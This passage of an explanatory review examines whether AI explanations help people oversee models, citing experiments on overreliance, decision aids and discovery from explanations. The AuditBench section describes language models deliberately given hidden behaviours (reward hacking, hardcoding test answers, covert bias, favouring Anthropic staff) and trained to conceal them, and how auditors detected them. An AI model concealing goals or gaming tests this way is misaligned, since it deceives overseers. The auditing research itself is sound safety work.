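People overrode the AI in 30.5% of all decisions, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those cases. Someone who accepted every verdict would have reached 75% accuracy, more than any of the groups. People needed to choose better which verdicts to reject, rather than simply reject more, and neither display helped them do that.

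Explanations may even remove the benefit of an AI's advice. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 early-stage projects entered in a competition run through MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

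Lane and colleagues reported in the 2025 abstract that evaluators with AI recommendations did better than those working alone, whether or not they also saw rationales, and that the rationales increased compliance without further improving decisions. The 2026 version, *Innovating with Generative AI*, reports that bare recommendations improved on unaided screening, but the same recommendations with rationales did not. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the paper as finding that rationales worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Evaluators were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject a project, even when an expert panel would have kept it.

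In this study, "wrong" means that the expert panel disagreed. Nobody knows whether the rejected projects would have succeeded, and experts can reject good ideas that look unusual. The result therefore shows that rationales moved evaluators away from the panel's judgement, but not that the evaluators made worse choices. The change between versions is another reason to be cautious about the size of the harm.

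Other experiments suggest how explanations might interfere with checking. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. People said they valued the explanations, but their decisions and confidence didn't change significantly.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who saw only an AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent without explanations. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide. The tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment spent longer on each case too, so a manager can't assume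 that an officer who spends longer on an explained recommendation is checking it.

### When an answer is cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) proposes a way to reconcile these findings. It argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions than either they or the AI would make alone only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. If the explanation only describes how the system reached the answer, people still have to solve the problem themselves or take the answer on trust.

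In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggested that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and that explanations had often failed because they made checking no easier. They tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, in which a simulated AI proposed an exit from a maze. Finding the exit from a large maze unaided is slow, but if the AI highlights its route, a person can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall.

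Explanations helped more when they saved people more work in checking answers. Highlighted routes reduced overreliance in hard mazes, but not in easy ones, which people could readily solve themselves. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less. Offering more money for right answers also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people had been able to check some of the answers but hadn't thought it worthwhile.

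The maze experiments are good evidence because the researchers directly varied how much effort checking took. Using effort to explain the results of other experiments afterwards is riskier. If we call an explanation easy to check because people caught the mistakes, we are only restating the result, so we should judge how easy it was to check from the task itself.

On that basis, the idea fits much of the evidence. To answer an LSAT question, people judge whether an argument works, and a written explanation gives reasons they can compare with the argument line by line. In the first version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues suggested that written explanations work less well for visual puzzles because people have to turn sentences back into shapes and positions. For the used cars, the AI could point to a scratch or high mileage, but this didn't settle whether the price was reasonable. For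 the competition entries, the evaluators had no document that could show which project would succeed.

But the idea doesn't fully explain the LSAT results. The human experts also gave reasons in words, yet people who saw their explanations were only 55.5% accurate, compared with 72.5% for those who saw the language model's. Cohen and colleagues had taken the experts' explanations from Bansal and colleagues, who had found no benefit from explanations in their own experiment. Perhaps the language model's arguments were easier to follow. It was told to describe each of the four options and how it related to the question, which may have made the options easier to compare. Nobody measured how long each kind of explanation took to check, so this remains a guess.

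People also need to know what information means before it can save them effort. The conflict between the photographs and the specifications took no effort to notice, but nobody had told people whether it made a mistake more likely.

The bank's officer can check some parts of an explanation easily. If it cites debts of £40,000, she can look in the file and find that someone typed an extra zero. If it cites the age of the applicant's car, she can confirm the age, but she still won't know whether the applicant will repay. The explanation can therefore help her catch an error in the data but not necessarily one in the prediction.

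An unfaithful explanation can still make an answer checkable. A route through a maze proves that the exit is reachable, even if the AI guessed the exit and drew the route afterwards. People can check the route against the maze without knowing how the AI works. In the experiment with coloured bands on wandering lines, by contrast, people had to predict the AI's classifications, so they needed an explanation that described the AI accurately.

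An accurate explanation can also lead people to reject outputs that are correct. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people read short biographies and decided whether to override an AI's guess that someone was a teacher or a professor. Some explanations highlighted relevant words such as "research", and others highlighted gendered words such as "she". People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when gendered words were highlighted, because they suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. Even if the word "she" makes a model less likely to guess "professor", its guess about a particular woman may still be right. A highlighted gendered word is a good reason to investigate the model, but it doesn't show which of the model's answers are wrong.

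Expertise can make checking easier. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a skin cancer experiment in which clinicians noticed more of the AI's mistakes than lay people, who tended to accept its wrong diagnoses. People judging car prices also overrode wrong verdicts more often if they knew more about cars. But expertise can make people too ready to reject good advice. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, tutors accepted fewer wrong labels than online workers but were right less often overall (71.2% against 74.7%) because they overrode so many correct labels.

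Some decisions have no right answer that anyone could check. In an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, described in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, fifty specialists in estimating causes from data analysed a policy with an AI agent. For each of several choices about method, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

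No group in the experiment heard the agent's preference without its reasons, so the results can't show how much the reasons contributed. They also can't show overreliance in the usual sense, because neither option was wrong. But a manager who asked these specialists why they had chosen a method would often have heard the AI's argument without learning where it came from.

### Changing what people see, and when

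Since explanations often fail to prompt checking, some researchers have tried to make people think before they receive advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this with 199 people, who chose ingredients to replace in meals to cut carbohydrates. Some had to choose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and its explanation.

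However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a bank that chose its interface by asking officers which they preferred might well pick the wrong one. The benefits were also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Deciding first doesn't guarantee that people will use an explanation well. Everyone in Cohen and colleagues' step-by-step experiment had to answer the puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, and the explanations still didn't improve their accuracy.

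Another option is to show how likely the AI's answer is to be right. This can work only if the number tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. According to the first version of Cohen and colleagues' paper, DCNet's probabilities for the visual puzzles tracked its accuracy fairly well, but ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen LSAT answer a very high probability whether or not it was right. The researchers got ChatGPT-5's figures by asking it to write down its confidence, not by reading them from its internal calculations. This may be why people who saw these figures did no better overall than people who saw only the answer.

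Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if a computer had used DCNet's probabilities to decide when to accept the AI's answer. Their rule accepted the answer if its probability was more than 10 percentage points above that of the next option, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people decided. The rule would have kept more of the AI's right answers than people did (95.0%), but corrected fewer of its wrong ones (31.2%, compared with 37.5%). The researchers set the threshold before looking at people's performance, but they haven't yet tried the rule with a new group.

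Some interfaces are designed to show a system's bias rather than its reasons for a single answer. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a visual display of an AI's bias with 48 people making parole decisions. Decisions made with the display were significantly fairer than those made alone or with AI advice but no display. But the display didn't significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's advice, and it made the system harder to use. The fairer decisions therefore don't show that people got better at rejecting the AI's mistakes.

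*Innovating with Generative AI* concludes from Lane and colleagues' results that leaving out rationales may be the cleanest choice in screening. This makes sense for projects whose success nobody can check yet, but in the LSAT experiment it would have removed the most useful help. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, along with information about how reliable the AI is in such cases. That might keep people from being falsely reassured when the verdicts agree, but it hasn't been tested, and it would work only where conflict predicts mistakes. Other researchers would go further and replace the recommendation with evidence.

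Another option is to keep the AI's advice from influencing people's judgement at all. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. The paper compared this with explained advice, using 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people from earlier experiments. The independent procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. In one dataset from expert dermatologists, explanations had not improved accuracy over the AI's advice alone, but independent judgements raised it by 3 percentage points.

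The bank could use this procedure by hiding the model's recommendation until an officer has recorded her own decision. It would need a second officer for every disagreement, which could become expensive if disagreements were common. And if the first officer and the model made the same mistake, nobody would look at the application again.

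## Do explanations yield new hypotheses that hold up?

An explanation may give the bank a hypothesis to test even if it doesn't help the loan officer with today's application. If the explanations of several refusals mention a recent change of address, the bank can investigate whether its model counts a move against applicants, and whether people who have just moved repay less often.

The first question needs a test on edited applications, and the second needs repayment records, preferably for loans the model didn't learn from. The usual procedure is to get an explanation, state a falsifiable hypothesis, and test it with evidence that doesn't depend on the explanation. The "new knowledge" from the heart-rhythm tree was a hypothesis tested only on other patients from the same hospital.

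### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

Researchers can measure how well investigators form hypotheses about a system by hiding something in it for them to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective involving reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective examined the model with auditing tools, and three found it.

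A test with four teams and one model is too small to show which tools are worth having, and participants can't repeat it once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour in some models with example conversations that showed it, and in others with invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

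The investigator could always chat with the model and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. At the end of each run, the investigator made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set-up. The table shows some of the 13 set-ups.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
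| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| The model's activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without the second model, the same three tools did no better than chat alone.

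Those three tools produce text that may contain a clue to the model's behaviour, but they don't explain it. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and the investigator rarely discovered this through chat. When the model had to write users' messages, it made up users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to instil it.

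Listing a model's most active features did help in one case. The model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with the feature list. The list included features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But three other tools led to success in 14 or 15 runs, and the feature lists brought little benefit across all the models. Tools that used the model's activations helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. For models with the stronger training against confessing, these tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

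The investigator sometimes had good evidence and still formed the wrong hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Its feature list pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Another model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to find the right one among so many.

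The investigator also wasted effort on false leads, because models whose activations the researchers had shifted towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

The success rates are generous in one respect, because a run counted as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. A real auditor would not know which guesses were right, so she would have to test all ten. The researchers also warn that behaviours instilled by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge on their own. However, a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the feature lists.

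### From a model's pattern to a theorem

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Knot theorists describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop bends or stretches. Some invariants come from the geometry of the space around the knot and others from algebra. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021, *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*) suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds. They trained a neural network to predict the signature, a whole number from the algebraic side, from a list of geometric measurements. The network predicted the signature correctly for 78% of the knots in a test set, compared with a baseline of 25%.

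This suggested that a relationship existed but didn't show what it was. The researchers calculated how much a slight change in each measurement would affect the network's error, as in a saliency map, and averaged the result over many knots. Three measurements had the largest effects, and a new network that received only those three was just as accurate. The mathematicians then combined the three into a single quantity called the natural slope. A simple linear model that used only the slope also reached 78% accuracy.

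Their first conjecture was that two constants, c₁ and c₂, exist such that for every hyperbolic knot (a large class that includes most knots)

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

where the volume is another geometric invariant. Several large datasets supported it. The knots that the team generated included about 1.7 million with up to 16 crossings and about a million random ones drawn with 80 crossings. But the conjecture was false. The researchers had also built knots from braids with repeating patterns, specifically to try to disprove it, and some of these broke the rule. They then brought in the injectivity radius, one of the next measurements on the network's list, and proved that a constant c exists such that

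|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The datasets were a weak test because they contained few, if any, knots of the kind that breaks the first rule, and adding more random knots might not have helped. The same paper proposes a formula in another area of mathematics, which the researchers had checked in about three million cases but not proved. Those checks are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they may also have included few or no cases of the kind that would break the formula.

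It isn't clear how much the neural network contributed to the knot result. A linear model did equally well with the slope, so ordinary statistics might have revealed the relationship to someone who had thought of the right quantity. The network showed that a relationship was worth looking for and which measurements to start with.

Training a new model on the measurements that an explanation points to also shows how much of the original model's pattern people can describe. Hicks and colleagues trained a network to tell a person's sex from an electrocardiogram, which is nearly impossible for a cardiologist, and it was right 89% of the time. Their attention maps, a version of Grad-CAM, highlighted the large spike in each heartbeat, especially its downward slope. The researchers then trained a logistic regression on the spike's duration and the heights and timing of its peaks. It was right 73%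 of the time, compared with 69% using the duration alone. The maps had apparently located much of the information, since blanking out the spike hurt the network's performance more than blanking out any other wave, but the researchers' measurements captured only part of what the network had found in the spike.

### Who names the pattern?

People who study a heat map may read their own ideas into it. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, call this the Rorschach test problem. If they had come up with a hypothesis themselves by looking at their algorithm's output, they couldn't have known whether the algorithm had contributed anything.

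They wanted to know what influences American judges who decide which defendants to jail before trial. By law, the decision should depend on a prediction of the defendant's risk. Yet a neural network that saw only the defendant's mug shot could account for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial features that psychologists had already studied didn't explain away its success. To find out what it had picked up, Ludwig and Mullainathan used the following procedure:

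1. A program altered a mug shot to raise or lower the network's predicted chance of detention. This produced pairs of artificial faces that were otherwise as similar as possible.
2. Online participants guessed which face in each pair the network had rated more likely to be jailed. They received feedback, and their accuracy rose from a little above half to nearly 70%.
3. The participants described the difference in words. Many of them named the same thing, which was how well groomed the person looked.
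4. Other participants rated mug shots for grooming, and the researchers compared these ratings with the network's predictions and the judges' decisions.

They then made new pairs that didn't differ in grooming. This time, participants noticed how wide or full the face was.

Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the least-groomed quarter. They also jailed people with heavier faces less often, by 7 points. For comparison, the difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points. People who worked in a public defender's office and a legal aid society were not familiar with either pattern.

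The procedure supports the claim about judges better than the claim about the network. Ratings of grooming correlated with the network's predictions, but the network might have used something else that tends to go with grooming. This doesn't matter for the claim about judges, because the ratings can be compared directly with the judges' decisions.

In a laboratory experiment, participants made imaginary detention decisions after seeing criminal records and randomly altered mug shots. They were more likely to jail people whose faces the researchers had made less groomed or less heavy. Random alteration rules out many other explanations, but the participants weren't judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open whether these features themselves change judges' decisions. They also stress that the face predicts the judge's decision, not the defendant's behavior.

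Sometimes nobody can name the pattern clearly, and researchers have to test it another way. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human. They compared sequences of moves it preferred with those it rejected. For each comparison, they searched for a small set of weights on the network's activations that gave the preferred sequence a higher score at every step. They treated each set as a possible concept.

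To test whether each candidate concept could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version played better in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't represent those concepts consistently better than human games did, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

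Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
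| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, performance improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose a natural move that developed a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn near the king, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which worked only because that pawn had moved. The grandmasters called some of these ideas new and "not natural". Schut and colleagues tried to describe what the puzzles for one concept had in common, but say their description may be incomplete.

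The improvement may have had other causes. Some later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions would have helped settle this. The researchers made that comparison with the computer students, and those trained on random positions learned much less.

Another limitation is that the study scored solutions by whether they matched AlphaZero's choices, so the results show only that the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero. AlphaZero's moves are probably good, given how strong it is, but showing that the concepts improve human play would require a separate measure, such as game results or evaluation by a different chess program.

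### The hypotheses that fail

Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues (2025) report their failures unusually clearly in *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants*, a study of the genetics of the heart. They trained a network on more than a million electrocardiograms from a Boston hospital to compress each heartbeat into a few numbers and then redraw it from them. The network ended up using 20 numbers, and its drawings closely matched the originals. The researchers could see what each number represented by changing it, holding the others fixed, and watching how the shape of the heartbeat changed.

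The researchers compared these 20 features with genetic data from 31,118 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and found 65 regions of the genome that were associated with at least one feature. Standard measurements of the same heartbeats did not reveal 27 of these regions, but they revealed 13 others that the network's features did not. Earlier studies had already linked all but one of the 65 regions to the electrocardiogram. This is good evidence that the features reflect something real about the heart, but it also means that only one of the regions was a new discovery.

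The researchers then relaxed their statistical threshold and found 46 regions that nobody had previously linked to the electrocardiogram. They tested these in 18,987 other participants, whose data became available later. Six regions showed an association in the same direction with a p-value below 0.05. If none of the 46 associations were real, about one would have passed this test by chance, so most of the six are probably real. Some of the 40 that failed may also be real, because weak effects are harder to detect in the smaller second group.

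Two of the six regions also appeared in an analysis of the standard measurements with the same relaxed threshold, so finding them didn't require the network. Without the second group, the paper could have reported 46 new regions, and readers could not have known which to believe. The researchers still want experiments on heart cells and animals to find out what the genes do.

Most accounts of discovery through explanations don't give such a count. Davies and colleagues describe two successful projects, and Ludwig and Mullainathan describe one. Researchers rarely write papers about projects that produced a plausible hypothesis that didn't hold up, so we can't use the published cases to estimate how often an explanation leads to a discovery.

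Selection can also make the published hypotheses less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses suggested by explanations, of which 50 are true. Their test detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones. It will pass 40 true hypotheses and about 48 false ones, so if only these are published, more than half of the published hypotheses will be false, even though the researchers ran every test honestly. Retesting the hypotheses that passed, using new data and an equally good test, would leave 32 true ones and two or three false ones.

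The knot theorem has been proved, so it is true no matter how many other conjectures failed. But for claims about judges or genes, readers need to know how many hypotheses the researchers tested and whether the result held up in data that wasn't used to form the hypothesis.

### True ideas from unfaithful explanations

An unfaithful explanation can still lead to a true hypothesis about the world. Suppose the network that makes the bank's decisions ignores addresses, but the letter-writing program often cites a recent change of address. It does so because it imitates old letters by loan officers, and experienced officers used to mention such changes. An analyst reads the letters, checks the repayment records and finds that people who have just moved do miss more payments.

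Her finding is as reliable as the records and her analysis of them. It would be no more or less true if she had got the idea from a customer or a newspaper. Likewise, if the saliency scores for the knots turned out to be badly wrong, the theorem would still hold, because its proof doesn't rely on the network.

Faithfulness still affects how quickly researchers make discoveries. An accurate network has learned real patterns in its data, so an explanation that describes those patterns correctly should give better leads than one that merely sounds sensible. If one in four suggestions is right, researchers will need about four tests for each discovery, compared with about 20 if one in 20 is right. The difference hardly matters when a test means searching records that the bank already has, but it matters a great deal when each test takes months in a laboratory.

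Overseers depend on faithfulness much more than researchers do, because they often act on an explanation without testing it. A researcher who tests a false hypothesis loses some time but finds the error. If a compliance officer approves the loan model because she read that it relies on debts and payment history, nothing in her procedure will reveal the error if that explanation is false.

Missing something also matters more for an auditor than for the genetics researchers. The researchers could be pleased with six new regions even if their method had missed a hundred others. An auditor who misses one fault in a model may have let a dangerous system through, even if she found six others. Like the researchers, she can take ideas from an unfaithful explanation, as long as she tests each one on the model.

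Confirming a hypothesis also doesn't show that the explanation that suggested it was faithful to the model. Even after the analyst confirms that recent movers miss more payments, the bank has no evidence that its network counts a recent move against anyone.

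## Does oversight need explanations at all?

Testing whether an explanation is faithful is hard, and explanations help people catch mistakes only in some tasks. The bank could instead measure how often its model is right and not explain the model's decisions. Several philosophers think this would be acceptable even where mistakes are serious. Their opponents want explanations but disagree among themselves about why, and about whether the bank may use a model that nobody can interpret.

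### If the system is accurate enough

For about 70 years, doctors prescribed aspirin because they knew it relieved pain, though nobody knew how. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should judge AI in much the same way. According to *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026), London reasons that when nobody understands the underlying causes of a disease, a hospital that chooses an explainable system over a more accurate one will miss some illnesses and order some needless tests. He argues that doctors have a duty to prevent those harms. He adds that people explain their own decisions imperfectly, so there is little reason to hold machines to a higher standard.

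Buijsman compares this with the philosopher John Rawls's account of criminal trials. A trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure. By the same reasoning, a refusal from the bank is justified if the model is right often enough and the bank applies it consistently.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a version of this view that requires a system to agree with expert knowledge as well as score well on tests. A program that predicted criminality from photographs of faces would fail, however well it scored, because experts don't regard the shape of a face as a reliable sign of criminality. In that example, the problem is clear from the input alone. Experts do accept X-rays as an input, so a network that relies on the side markers in them could pass this requirement until someone found out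 what it was using.

Maya Krishnan argues that a bank can check its model for discrimination by comparing refusal rates across groups, and can correct the model without knowing how it works. The comparison would reveal a large difference between groups, but an individual couldn't learn from it whether the model had treated her unfairly.

The comparison with drugs supports London less than it first appears to, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, whereas an accuracy test measures only the system's outputs. A person usually decides what to do with those outputs. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55.5% on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. In another, recruiters did worse with a more accurate system, apparently because they put in less effort.

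A hospital could meet this objection by running a trial that tests the system and the doctors using it together. Buijsman accepts that if patients still do better with the opaque system, someone who cares only about results has no reason to reject it. But the trial would have to continue after the system went into use, because its performance can change with new data. Aspirin works about the same from one year's patients to the next, but the COVID-19 networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

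### Whether explanations improve results

Buijsman thinks that people who care only about results should usually want explanations too. An overseer who sees only an output and an accuracy figure has little basis for deciding whether that output is wrong. If she could easily check the reasons for it, she would be less likely to disregard a good system or to stop monitoring it.

Most experiments with current methods don't support this, as Buijsman acknowledges. He replies that the people in several of these experiments also became no better at predicting what the system would do. The explanations evidently gave them no understanding, so we can learn little from the results about what understanding would achieve. This is a fair reading of the studies, but it makes the argument depend on explanations that hardly anyone can yet produce.

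His evidence that better explanations would help includes the maze experiments, in which people could check a highlighted route without knowing how the AI had found it. These results support giving overseers something they can check about the world, but not the stronger view that overseers need to know how the system works.

The argument is more convincing for correcting mistakes afterwards. An applicant can dispute a wrong figure for her debts if she knows which figure the bank used. But if she agrees with every fact in her file and still thinks the bank drew the wrong conclusion, she has to know how the bank reached it. Henin and Le Métayer have proposed letting people suggest a different decision rule and testing it against the system's own. Buijsman objects that nobody knows an opaque model's exact decision boundary, so it is hard to say how the alternative differs or why it is better.

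Engineers, too, want to know why a mistake happened, though they can sometimes tell without an explanation. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the highway. The moon's shape and colour suggested the cause. Subtler mistakes may require looking inside the network. To fix them, engineers can retrain the model on different data or alter the part of the network that seems responsible, but Buijsman notes that such alterations don't always have the intended effect.

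### Reasons as something people are owed

Other philosophers think the bank should explain its refusals even if the explanations improve nothing. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie similarly argue that a defendant in court should have the chance to speak and present evidence, even if the court would reach the right verdict without hearing from her.

Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. Before applying for a loan, a person needs to know roughly how the bank judges applicants, so that she can plan, perhaps by building up a longer payment history. After a refusal, she needs to know how the bank judged her, so that she can object to a mistake or to unfair treatment. Seth Lazar adds a political argument. Companies and governments use AI systems to exercise power over people, and he thinks this power is legitimate only if those people can hold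 it to account, even when the power serves the common good.

Michele Loi and colleagues, and Buijsman in earlier work, proposed meeting these aims by describing the system as a whole instead of explaining each decision. The description would cover the system's purpose, what its training rewarded, how accurate and how biased it is, and how well its human overseers perform. Buijsman no longer thinks this is enough, because an applicant could use the information to argue that the bank shouldn't use the system, but not that the bank had misjudged her in particular.

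Loan officers also give false reasons in good faith, like the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right. But an applicant can show an officer that her debts are smaller than the file suggests and ask the officer to reconsider. If the debts really were the reason for the refusal, the decision may change. The same evidence has no effect on a network that ignored her debts, even if the bank's letter gave them as the reason. So this argument for explanations, more than the others, needs them to be faithful.

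### Only models that people can read

If the bank used a readable model, it could take the reasons in its letters directly from the rule used to make the decision. Rudin wants organisations to use only such models for high-stakes decisions, partly because a separate explanation of a black box can be unfaithful. Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so this policy may not require giving up much accuracy. Where a readable scorecard performs as well as a neural network, as Hoadley found at Fair Isaac, using the network seems hard to justify.

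The choice is difficult when the black box is more accurate, as was the neural network that the pneumonia researchers rejected. London's argument counts against their decision, since a less accurate model misjudges more patients. But they had measured accuracy on records shaped by the special care that people with asthma received. The network's measured advantage may therefore have been larger than its advantage in use, and the researchers could not tell by how much.

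Readable models are also much harder to build for photographs and free text than for a table of facts about an applicant. Rudin's policy is strongest for decisions like the bank's, which make up a large share of the decisions people want to contest. It doesn't help a hospital decide what to do about an X-ray network that no readable model can match.

### Checking the outputs instead

Afroogh and colleagues want opaque models to be certified by qualified experts instead of explained to users. The experts would follow agreed procedures to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify how well it performs. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which means depending on a system because it performs consistently and people can verify its outputs. The American defence research agency DARPA made users' trust the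 central aim of the explainable AI programme it started in 2016. Afroogh and colleagues think the field has since put too much effort into post hoc explanations and too little into verification.

Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's review of 34 systems that generated explanations, which he selected from 165 articles. Most of the explanations were shallow. Explanations in which the user and the system respond to each other helped users' understanding the most but were the least common. Afroogh and colleagues don't object to readable models or to engineers using explanation tools for debugging, so they don't disagree with Rudin on those points.

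Verification works well when the correct answer is known soon. If a biopsy confirms a tumour, the doctor doesn't need to know how the AI found it. But when a bank refuses someone a loan, it never learns whether she would have repaid. To find out how often its refusals are wrong, it would have to lend to a random sample of people the model would reject, then wait years for the results. Meanwhile, it would be certifying the model on approved applicants, who have the least reason to complain about its decisions.

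Experts can also certify a system whose fault doesn't show up in their test cases, as with the tagged horse pictures. To catch that fault, an expert has to think of testing pictures with the tag edited out, and explanations are one way to get that idea.

### Giving the system a different job

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, Miller (2023) argues that the trouble starts when a system recommends a decision. He imagines two friends, both with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller compares current systems to Bluster and proposes building ones like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

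The bank officer would not see a score or a recommendation to refuse the loan. If she proposed a smaller loan, the program would list the applicant's eleven years without a missed payment as evidence for it and the applicant's high debts as evidence against it. She could then ask about lending the full amount, or about refusing, and see the evidence for and against each.

Miller bases this on research into how experts decide. They use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few, then look for evidence about each. Good experts look for evidence against their favourite as well as for it. A recommendation interrupts this process by fixing their attention on one option, and an explanation that gives only reasons to accept the recommendation makes this worse.

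He also observes that a doctor using a diagnostic tool has to work out which disease would explain the patient's symptoms and, separately, what inside the tool explains its output. Explainable AI usually offers help with understanding the tool, although the doctor's main concern is the patient. Evaluative AI would offer evidence about the patient. The doctor would need to check whether that evidence was true, but she can often do this without understanding the tool.

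When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak support, because people don't always like the designs that help them most, as Buçinca's experiment with meals showed. Miller's paper proposes the approach but doesn't test it. A program that chooses which evidence to show can also steer people without recommending anything, by leaving out an inconvenient fact. Miller restricts the idea to fairly important decisions that come up rarely, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. That would suit an officer who reviews disputed refusals, but not one who processes hundreds of applications a week.

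Buijsman reaches a similar conclusion from a different direction. What people need to have explained, he argues, is the decision, and an opaque system can contribute to a decision without appearing in the explanation. He gives three examples:

- A system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. Doctors run the tests and explain their diagnosis by the results.
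- In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system examined each mammogram independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the woman went for further tests. The arrangement found more cancers and saved a good deal of work.
- A health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score highly enough. An employee examines all the others without any help from the system, and approves many of them.

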